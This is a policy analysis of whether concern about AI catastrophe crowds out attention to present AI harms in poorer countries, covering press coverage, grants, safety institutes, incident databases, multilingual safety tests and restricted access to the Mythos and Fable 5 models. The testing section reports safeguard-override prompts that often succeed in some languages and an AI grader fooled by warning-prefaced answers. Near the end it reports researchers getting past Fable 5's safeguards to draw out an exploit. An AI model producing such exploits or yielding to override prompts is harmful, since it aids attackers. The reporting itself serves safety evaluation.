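Existential risk made up the largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and the smallest in Africa. African outlets gave 55.6% of their coverage to societal risks, more than outlets in any other region.

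These figures limit how much coverage of present harms existential risk could have displaced in the press. If editors had replaced every article that mentioned existential risk with one solely about present harms, about one article in 14 would have changed. Many of those articles presumably covered present harms too, so the number that displaced such coverage is lower. Existential risk got nearly four times as many articles as environmental damage, so critics concerned about water and mining have more reason to complain than those concerned about jobs. But environmental damage also got far less coverage than privacy, a gap that nobody blames on privacy campaigners.

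The ceiling is approximate. The researchers used an OpenAI model to sort the articles, and when they checked a sample by hand, about 15% of the model's labels were plainly wrong. They reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. This excluded concentrated power, one of the critics' main concerns. None of the articles came from Latin American outlets or from behind a paywall, and a passing mention counted as much as a front-page warning.

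The share also depends on the definition. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted articles from six countries into different categories, one of which combined dangerous capabilities with ordinary failures and limitations. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, well above the 7% for existential risk but below the 37.3% for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Those harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, the highest share of the six countries, but only 28.9% of Indian ones. The two studies cover the same months and use the same news database, so they are not independent. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a separate analysis of three leading American dailies, also found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

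News coverage is therefore little evidence that catastrophe takes a large share of attention, least of all in Africa. Catastrophe can hardly have crowded present harms out of African governments' AI strategies either, since Iluobe and Selvan found little about it in most of those strategies. If displacement affects poorer countries, it more likely happens through decisions made abroad about what donors fund and what is discussed at international meetings.

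### Where the grants go

Catastrophic risk does receive a large share of philanthropic funding for AI risks. The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is expected to come from Coefficient Giving. These totals may count some grants twice, and several of the figures are guesses.

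Nobody seems to have produced a comparable funding total for present harms. The largest recent pledge is Humanity AI, in which ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the arts, labour, democracy, education and security among the foundations' areas of focus. The coalition's first grants totalled $18 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

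Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in 2025 through 149 grants in 13 countries. One recipient provides AI-based advice to small farmers and another improves forecasts for medical aid, so much of this money helps people use AI rather than protecting them from it. Even if all of it counted as spending on present harms, the two sources together would provide about $175 million a year, less than a third of the 2025 figure for catastrophic risk. Ordinary grants by other foundations, universities and governments would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

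The gap between the two totals does not show, however, that one kind of funding displaced the other. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, and Macroscopic, the Swiss non-profit, also gives to animal welfare. If their donors stopped fearing catastrophe, they would probably move most of the money to their other causes and little of it to lawyers for content moderators. Evidence of displacement would be a foundation that switched from funding work on discrimination to funding work on rogue AI. Ford and MacArthur, two of the better-known American funders of work on social justice, instead joined the Humanity AI pledge in October 2025, more than two years after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction. They might have pledged more without such warnings, but nothing in the public record suggests this.

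The risk of displacement is greater among donors who have not yet chosen a cause. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant sums to AI safety, and is looking for more. Some of these donors might otherwise have become interested in AI through surveillance or workers' rights. Skilled people may be harder to replace than money, especially where there are few of them, as when a Nairobi lawyer spends three years on the governance of frontier models that could have gone to work on facial recognition.

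### Meetings and institutes

Time at official meetings is limited, and the critics have a good example in the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered everything AI might do to society, including to elections and human rights. The British organisers replied that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies have comparable money and access to ministers, but the organisers did not show that they do. Nobody appears to have timed the discussions at later summits or UN meetings by type of risk.

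Britain's AI institute is a closer test because its official description changed. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were addressing. He added that future risks might come from the models themselves.

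Bias dropped off the list while loss of control stayed on it, which looks like displacement. However, Kyle told the UK Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters much the same, according to Fortune (2025). If they were right, Sunak's promise about social harms had never had much effect on the institute's priorities.

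Economic growth and national security are more likely causes of the change than fear of catastrophe. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic intended to help the economy. AI Now, which is critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. Both priorities were competing with bias for ministers' attention, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

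In the United States, people worried about bias and people worried about runaway AI both lost ground to a government that wanted fewer limits on American companies. When the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained about "censorship and regulations". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to secure American dominance of international standards. It mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control, although it did refer to covert malicious behaviour by adversaries' systems, which comes fairly close to the latter.

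### When one worry helps another

Alarm about advanced AI could also bring in money, staff and laws that help with present harms. For example, the British government built the institute largely because it feared frontier AI. When Kyle reorganised it, he added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes that AI could enable. The institute's technical staff could now work on crimes that were already harming people.

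The help went to fraud and child abuse, which police forces and voters already took seriously. The critics write mostly about discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work, and testing whether a model can help design a pathogen does nothing for a content moderator in Nairobi.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered more of the critics' concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told federal agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and fraud. Alarm about frontier models probably helped produce such a long order so quickly. But the White House had published a blueprint on AI and civil rights a year earlier, before ChatGPT, so the sections on present harms might have been written without that alarm. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

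In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff think AI ethics has had unusual success in getting policy attention for an emerging technology. They point out that government documents on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. But adding a section to a strategy takes a government almost no effort, so this is better evidence of attention than of funding or enforcement.

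Whether concern about one AI risk helps or harms efforts on another depends largely on how the total resources for AI risks change. A hypothetical ministry might spend its entire AI-risk budget of $10 million a year on present harms before its officials start to hear about catastrophic risks.

| Invented case | New total | Spent on catastrophe | Spent on present harms | Present harms without the talk | Effect on present harms |
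|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is fixed | $10m | $3m | $7m | $10m | −$3m |
| The budget doubles because of the alarm | $20m | $8m | $12m | $10m | +$2m |
| The budget would have doubled anyway | $20m | $8m | $12m | $20m | −$8m |

If the budget is fixed, the critics are right that spending on catastrophe displaces spending on present harms. If alarm about catastrophe persuades parliament to double the budget, present harms gain $2 million, even though catastrophe takes 40% of the money rather than 30%. So a larger share for catastrophe does not prove displacement. But if parliament would have doubled the budget anyway, perhaps because of ChatGPT, present harms receive $8 million less than they would have without the alarm. An auditor could not tell these last two cases apart, because the accounts are the same in both.

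Budgets grow more easily in Washington, where one alarming hearing can lead to a new programme, than in a country whose lenders limit its spending. Displacement is therefore more plausible in poorer countries once catastrophic risk is on their agendas, although there is less sign so far that it is.

### Evidence that would decide it

Grant records would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could sort every public AI grant since about 2015 by type of risk and recipient's country, then check whether donors who began to fund work on catastrophe cut their grants for present harms or for something unrelated. It would also help to ask donors what they would otherwise have funded, though their answers would not always be reliable.

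For governments, the best test would compare countries that set up AI safety institutes with similar countries that did not. If displacement is real, data-protection and equality regulators in the first group should have lost staff, money or enforcement cases relative to those in the second. The institutes opened in different years, which would help separate their effect from that of ChatGPT. Few poorer countries have such institutes, so the comparison would mostly test the argument in rich ones.

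An experiment could test for displacement among officials in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia. Researchers could brief a random half of them on loss of control of AI, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed sum among hospitals, roads, data protection, AI catastrophe and other uses. A further question could let the officials ask parliament for more money. If the briefed officials took the money for catastrophe from roads, work on present AI harms would have lost no money. If they took it from data protection and didn't ask for more, the critics would be right that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms in those ministries.

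## Which harms go unrecorded and untested

An official dividing money between AI risks can only weigh the harms she has heard of. If nobody records how AI harms people in poorer countries, or tests AI systems in their languages, she may neglect those harms even if nobody warns her about an AI catastrophe.

### How a harm enters the record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Incident 1814 concerns a Seattle woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly guided her through reducing her seizure medication. The entry draws on a New York Times story of 8 November 2026.

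A similar death in a Tanzanian village would be much less likely to appear in a public database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a harm has to pass before it appears in one. The Tanzanian examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it could fail in the village |
|---|---|---|
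| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The family blames the illness |
| Attribution | Someone connects the harm with AI | Nobody looks at her phone |
| Recording | Someone writes it down, and the record survives | The clinic loses its paper register |
| Reporting | The record reaches someone who will publish it | No journalist covers the district |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only report is on Swahili radio |
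| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | Nobody can show that AI was involved |

The losses multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose nine cases in ten get through each stage in one country, and five in ten in another. The database would hold 53% of the cases from the first country and under 2% of those from the second. If both countries suffered the same number of harms, the database would list 34 times as many for the first. Even a recorded case affects policy only if a researcher or official later cites it.

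Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could fill some of the gaps. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. All of them cover a narrow range of cases. India has no general AI law, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the country's telecoms rules instead of waiting for one.

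### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles for human editors to check. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named contributors.

The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep between 10 and 30. They label each one an incident if AI did harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could, and tag the country where it occurred. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which the OECD acknowledges are probably only a subset of the world's cases.

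There seems to be no count of incidents by language, but the news sources used give some idea of the distribution. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that the AI Incident Database drew most often on the Guardian, with 143 reports by May 2024, followed by the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post and other British and American outlets. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents.

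The database had no field for country at the time, so Agarwal and Nene took their geographical figures from another public collection, AIAAIC. It listed 905 incidents, of which 47% were in the United States, 6.5% in Britain, 5.9% in China and 2.3% in India. No African or Latin American country was among the countries with the most incidents.

More recently, Marie Iradukunda, a researcher at ILINA in Nairobi, calculated that African cases averaged about 1.3% of the OECD monitor's total and 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's between February 2020 and July 2026 (*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, 2026). Both figures look low, given that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and roughly a tenth of its internet users. The AI Incident Database's share may be three times the OECD's because it scans African news outlets and fact-checking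 services. If so, the number of recorded cases depends heavily on how hard people look for them.

Most African cases in these databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that these are easier to discover than slow or hidden harms, such as a biased decision inside a government office. That is plausible, but the pattern may not be particular to Africa. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of AI systems in the whole AI Incident Database.

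People who fear a catastrophe from AI also have reason to want better records of AI harms in Africa. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, an armed group in West and Central Africa, had used leading AI models extensively, including to plan attacks. The same models are available almost everywhere, so evidence from the Lake Chad Basin could help developers and governments protect people elsewhere.

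The databases' totals also rise and fall with news coverage. The OECD (2026) found that reported incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI-related events in the news. Its monitor also collects articles on an event for only four days, and later articles may create a separate entry. An American lawsuit covered for a year could therefore be counted several times, while a Tanzanian case with no coverage would not be counted. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect how people report harms more than how often harms occur.

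Studies that use the databases inherit these gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections. It did not record the children's countries and cautions against treating its figures as global. Every case came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company, so none included a child's own account.

### Incidents per user in two countries

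Epidemiologists adjust for population when they compare countries' case numbers, because a bigger population will normally have more cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies the same principle to AI, for example by measuring incidents with driverless cars relative to the miles those cars had driven in California.

The AIAAIC figures allow a rough comparison of the United States and India. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 850 million weekly users worldwide in December 2025, about 18% of them American.

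| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents, May 2024 | 424 | 21 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users, winter 2025–26 | about 153 million | about 100 million |
| Incidents per million users | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The United States has 20 times as many recorded AI incidents as India, and 13 times as many per user. If AI harmed Indian users as often as American ones and reporting were equally good, India would have about 277 incidents on record instead of 21.

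Part of the gap has other explanations. AIAAIC's country label can refer to where an incident originated, so a fault at a Californian company may count as American even if it hurt people in Delhi. The user figures are nearly two years newer than the incidents, and if India's user base grew faster than America's in that time, the true gap in 2024 was smaller. ChatGPT users are also an imperfect denominator, because many incidents involve other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, which are far more common in America. But cars can explain only a little of the gap. The whole database had 86 automotive incidents, and even if all were American, removing them would leave the American rate more than ten times the Indian one.

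The databases probably miss a larger share of harms in India than in the United States, though nobody can work out from these numbers how much larger. Indians may also suffer fewer harms per user. A low count fits both explanations, so critics who treat it as proof of many unrecorded harms are going beyond the evidence, as are ministers who treat it as proof of safety.

American records are sparse too. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave inadequate answers to Americans seeking support over suicide or self-harm in roughly 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimate is rough, since it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, but even a large error would leave nearly all of these conversations outside the database. The rising total can also mislead, because the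 share of conversations with inadequate answers fell from around 60% to around a third as the number seeking such support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies to study harms this private. Surveys would also suit countries with few journalists. An interviewer in rural Kenya could ask people whether anyone had ever used a faked voice to cheat them out of money, and would learn of cases that newspapers never reported.

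### Safety tests in ten languages

Tests can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but only in the languages that testers use. The most relevant official test comes from the international network of government AI institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, which Singapore led with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea.

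The teams tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Some prompts were innocent questions, while others invited a harmful answer. The teams translated the prompts and had native speakers check the translations, but some languages got only part of the set. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The published scores do not show which model is which.

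| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of acceptable answers | 85.1% | 73.7% |
| Share in every language tested | above 80% | above 60% |
| English privacy score, compared with the best other language | about 8% lower | about 14% lower |

Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, with all scores within about 10–15% of the English ones. Even a small drop in acceptable answers can mean a proportionally large rise in unacceptable ones. If a model answers acceptably 90% of the time in English and 80% in Swahili, Swahili speakers get twice as many unacceptable answers.

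The differences did not simply follow speakers' wealth. Models lagged in Japanese and Mandarin, as well as in Swahili, compared with English. Faced with attempts to override safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, and the Canadian team found no significant difference between English and Cantonese in how often answers were unacceptable. Poorer speakers did fare worse on basic competence, with invented facts and gibberish more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

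The exercise also tested whether AI can do the grading, which would make tests in many languages much cheaper. A third model graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%) but not Swahili. Its most common error was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, and miss the harmful content that followed. A country that relied on automatic grading could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

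These results are only indicative. Both models date from 2024, and the scores come from one run per language with few reviewers. Some translated prompts also made little sense in their new setting. For instance, the Canadian team found that some questions meant to test for misuse were not about anything illegal in Canada.

### When the question is harmless

A pregnant woman who asks whether she can take a painkiller could be hurt by a wrong answer, and a test that only checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests would miss that failure. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticises existing multilingual safety tests for treating safety as a matter of whether a model refuses. It adds that when a model writes poorly in a language, testers may struggle to tell a safety failure from bad grammar.

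The UN Scientific Panel's July report gave examples from Tigrinya, which 7–9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, machine translation had turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". Such a mistake could kill a patient without anyone intending harm. The examples do not show how common the mistakes are, or whether the newest models still make them.

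The Panel addressed languages again in November 2026, in a brief on capacity-building published just before the Bridgetown summit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, reports that the Panel found large performance gaps in many under-represented languages and that safety protections are easier to bypass in some low-resource languages. The Panel also found that countries can build AI capacity in several ways without developing frontier models. Systems designed for particular tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits.

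The brief emphasises sets of test questions that developers write with native speakers, which a government can use to check how a system performs in the country's languages before buying it. Secretary-General Guterres praised the same approach at the summit, saying that AI models can be less safe in languages "from African languages to Caribbean creoles" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

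Such tests are cheap and suit both sides of the argument about priorities, since one set of questions can cover bad medical advice and another help with weapons. But testing doesn't fix the faults it finds, and a ministry that can't change a foreign model still depends on the developer to fix them, unless it can buy another model.

UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* explains that a model's safety in a language cannot be properly tested until the model can recognise the script, understand the language and follow instructions in it. Models still cannot do all of this in most low-resource languages. The Panel estimated in July that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 or so languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. Far fewer than six in seven people are affected, because many of the other languages have only a few thousand speakers, many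 of whom also speak a bigger language.

### Whether better models will close the gap

Optimists expect this problem to shrink without much government help, and they have some evidence. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it published the model's scores on exam questions that translators had put into 14 languages. o1 scored lowest in Yoruba, but the gap between its Yoruba and English scores was clearly smaller than GPT-4o's had been earlier that year. Swiss universities have since built Apertus, an open model trained on 1,000 languages, although English still dominates its data, according to Digital Watch's *How Multilingual AI Bridges the Gap to Inclusive Access*.

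The joint government test also offers some support. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points in a single category, far more than the usual gap between English and other languages. If one model can do so much better than another of about the same age, weak safeguards in Swahili are avoidable. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* argues similarly about languages in general that "the barrier is no longer the technology" but a decision to collect the data, set the tests and make developers use them. It also says that leading models still serve only a small percentage of the world's languages effectively.

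Exam scores measure what a model knows, not whether it refuses to help a fraudster or understands a frightened patient. Safety could even get worse for a time as fluency improves, because a model that writes Telugu well is more useful to Telugu-speaking criminals, and its safeguards may not work in Telugu. There seems to be no public comparison of the strongest 2026 models' safety in languages such as Swahili and Telugu, so optimists can fairly claim that accuracy is improving, but not that safety is keeping up.

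Data for many languages also remain scarce. According to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*, a World Bank speaker said that high-income countries have over 80% of the world's datasets and sub-Saharan Africa has under 2%, nearly all of it in South Africa. Counting datasets is a crude measure because one can be a thousand times larger than another, but this is unlikely to fully explain such a wide gap.

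### How lists of risks inherit a geography

Researchers and governments often start from a published list of risks. One of the best known, the MIT AI Risk Repository, collects risks from existing papers and reports and sorts them into a common set of categories. MIT's incident tracker uses an AI model to sort the cases in the AI Incident Database into the same categories.

Geography can affect which harms are recorded at each step. Someone in Boston who writes a paper on AI risk will tend to use examples from the newspapers and studies she reads. People who compile a list of risks can include only what authors like her have written down. A person who later classifies an incident has to choose from the categories on the list, and the incidents come mostly from English-language news. A harm that occurs mainly in rural Malawi could be missing from the papers, the list and the incidents, and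 its absence from each would seem to confirm that the others were complete.

It is unclear how strongly this affects the MIT repository. Researchers could find out by recording where each source document's authors work and which countries their examples come from. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena did something similar for AI ethics guidelines in 2019.

The bias probably affects the weight of each category more than the choice of categories. A loan model that penalises poor districts of Lima fits under discrimination, wherever the author of that category lived. But an official who sees hundreds of entries for deepfakes and one for unfair lending may well conclude that deepfakes are the larger problem. In the tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents that involve malicious use. That share may be high partly because victims of fraud know that someone cheated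 them, while a rejected borrower may never learn that a model made the decision.

### The network launched in Delhi

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The founders were Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

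Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon, and that independent groups close to the users can see risks that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the coming year:

- tests of AI in many languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project
- a classification of harms related to gender, to improve incident reporting
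- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI health tools meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians

Speakers at the launch gave examples of what such work might find. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, suggested that a farming assistant with a male voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. She gave no cases to support this hypothesis, but few people in a Californian laboratory would think to test it.

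Nine months later, the network does not seem to have published a budget or results from any of the five projects. Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and a share of its data, apparently without naming a sum. The task is also very large. Masakhane works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led tests to thousands of languages and keep them going. Balaraman Ravindran of CeRAI warned that several similar networks were starting at once and might compete. In a framework for India, his centre has separately proposed a national database of AI incidents and an authority to run it.

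At the same summit, leading AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their systems and to develop tests of performance in more languages. Usage figures by country would supply the denominator missing from comparisons such as the one between India and the United States. But the commitments are voluntary, and Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that companies face "no penalty of not being safe". The network's guidelines for buyers could create a small penalty if health ministries refused to pay for an assistant that had failed a test in their patients' languages.

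## Whether restricting frontier AI would protect or exclude poorer countries

A health ministry can test a model in its patients' languages only if it has access to the model. In 2026 an American company, and then the American government, kept powerful new models from most of the world, both citing security.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council in September against "gatekeeping" in AI. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he wanted people to stay in control of AI at every stage and to limit how fast its capabilities grow, but he objected to a few countries setting the pace while restrictions held the others back. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so decisions about it "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". At the same session, the United States rejected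 international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Three different measures could count as gatekeeping, and their costs fall on different people.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Who gains safety | When it becomes gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Leading developers, and people whom newer models would have helped | Everyone, if rivals slow down too | The leaders slow others but not themselves |
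| Restricting who may use a model | Organisations without access | Organisations with access, and users of any software they repair | The criteria are secret or have no end date |
| Controlling exports of chips | Countries that can afford chips but can't get a licence | The exporting country and its allies, and perhaps others | The main purpose is to protect a commercial lead |

### When the leaders slow down

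Dar's warning applies least to slowing development. If only the leading companies have to pause, the gap between them and everyone else narrows. A clinic in Nairobi that uses a 2024 model loses nothing straight away, and Kenya's government gets more time to prepare, although time is of little use without money and staff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a case for restricting frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research, and it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The safety gain from the training delay is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that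 it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other companies are still working.

The first two steps limit Anthropic itself, so Pakistan would have little reason to object to them. But if selected partners keep getting new models during the pause on releases while everyone else waits for better filters, a longer pause means longer unequal access. None of the three steps determines who those partners should be.

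### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic had already faced that choice in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, including some the software's makers did not know about. The company feared that wide access would lead to large-scale cyberattacks, so it gave the model to selected organisations to help them repair their software first, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

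| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, most of them American, and soon Britain's AI Security Institute |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, a new model of the same class with strong safeguards; existing partners, to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
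| 12 June | Nobody, to either new model, after an order from the US government |
| 1 July | The public again, to Fable 5; some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier |

At first, many rich countries were excluded too. All 11 partners Anthropic named in April were American, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprint of a New York Times story. The European Commission met the company at least three times without getting access, and Germany's cybersecurity agency did not have access either. The president of Germany's central bank said all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

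Organisations in some rich countries waited only eight weeks for access. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists 14 of the countries in the June expansion, based on an unnamed source. Thirteen are high-income countries in Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific, and the other is India. The list is incomplete, so an African or Latin American organisation may also have been included.

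India was on that list, but most of its banks had to plan defences against a type of model they could not try. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called Mythos "a new challenge" in April. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India told banks to find the gaps in their defences and have a board-approved plan by the end of June. Only a few undisclosed Indian organisations got the model, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Financial technology firms had applied to test it under controlled conditions and were still waiting in mid-June. The Reserve Bank's deputy governor said that it was "fully prepared" to handle such threats, but he was also still waiting for details of how access would work.

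Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected in the New York Times story to a company restricting access on its own, using "opaque and unappealable" criteria. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian technology writer, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) that the important divide is between countries that can evaluate a dangerous capability before it spreads and those that can only react afterwards. He asks for early warnings, shared intelligence and limited testing partnerships rather than access to the model for everyone.

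### Protection and exclusion at once

Organisations without access still benefited, because much of the world runs the same software. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, a bank in Ghana can install the fix. But nobody outside the bank is likely to look for flaws in the programs a local supplier wrote for it.

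Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank in New York and a bank in Accra each have 100 serious flaws. At each bank, 80 are in products that banks everywhere use and 20 are in the bank's own programs. The makers of the shared products have Mythos and repair all 80 flaws.

| | New York bank, with access | Accra bank, without access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaws, repairs installed in time | 75 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
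| Own flaws found and fixed | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Flaws left when criminals get a similar model | 10 | 50 |

If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, criminals could have started exploiting all 100 flaws at both banks at once. The restriction halved the Accra bank's exposure but left it five times as exposed as the New York bank, which matters because criminals look for easy targets. The 30 flaws whose repairs the Accra bank failed to install are especially dangerous, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

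The Accra bank could have fixed most of its remaining flaws without Mythos. Anthropic also says that the models now find so many flaws that the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and repairing them. Many poorer countries may therefore benefit more from staff who can install repairs quickly than from access to the model.

Anthropic's choice of partners had a less obvious bias, towards populous countries. The company estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a few partners, but only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants. An attack that stopped every mobile payment in Kenya would affect far fewer people.

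FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on banking for the poor, found it unclear whether Glasswing's protection would reach microfinance lenders, mobile money companies and community banks. It describes how an attack on one technology company in India disrupted payments at nearly 300 small banks in July 2024. This case suggests that fair access does not require including every small bank in Glasswing, since access for their shared supplier could have helped to protect them all.

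The general release in June met only part of the need, because Fable 5 blocks security requests that could serve either attack or defence, and an older model answers them instead. The Accra bank could use Fable 5 for nearly everything except the security work that Glasswing's partners had been given Mythos to do.

### The June cut-off

Three days after that release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either new model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it thought the order followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

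Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, once the company had added a filter.

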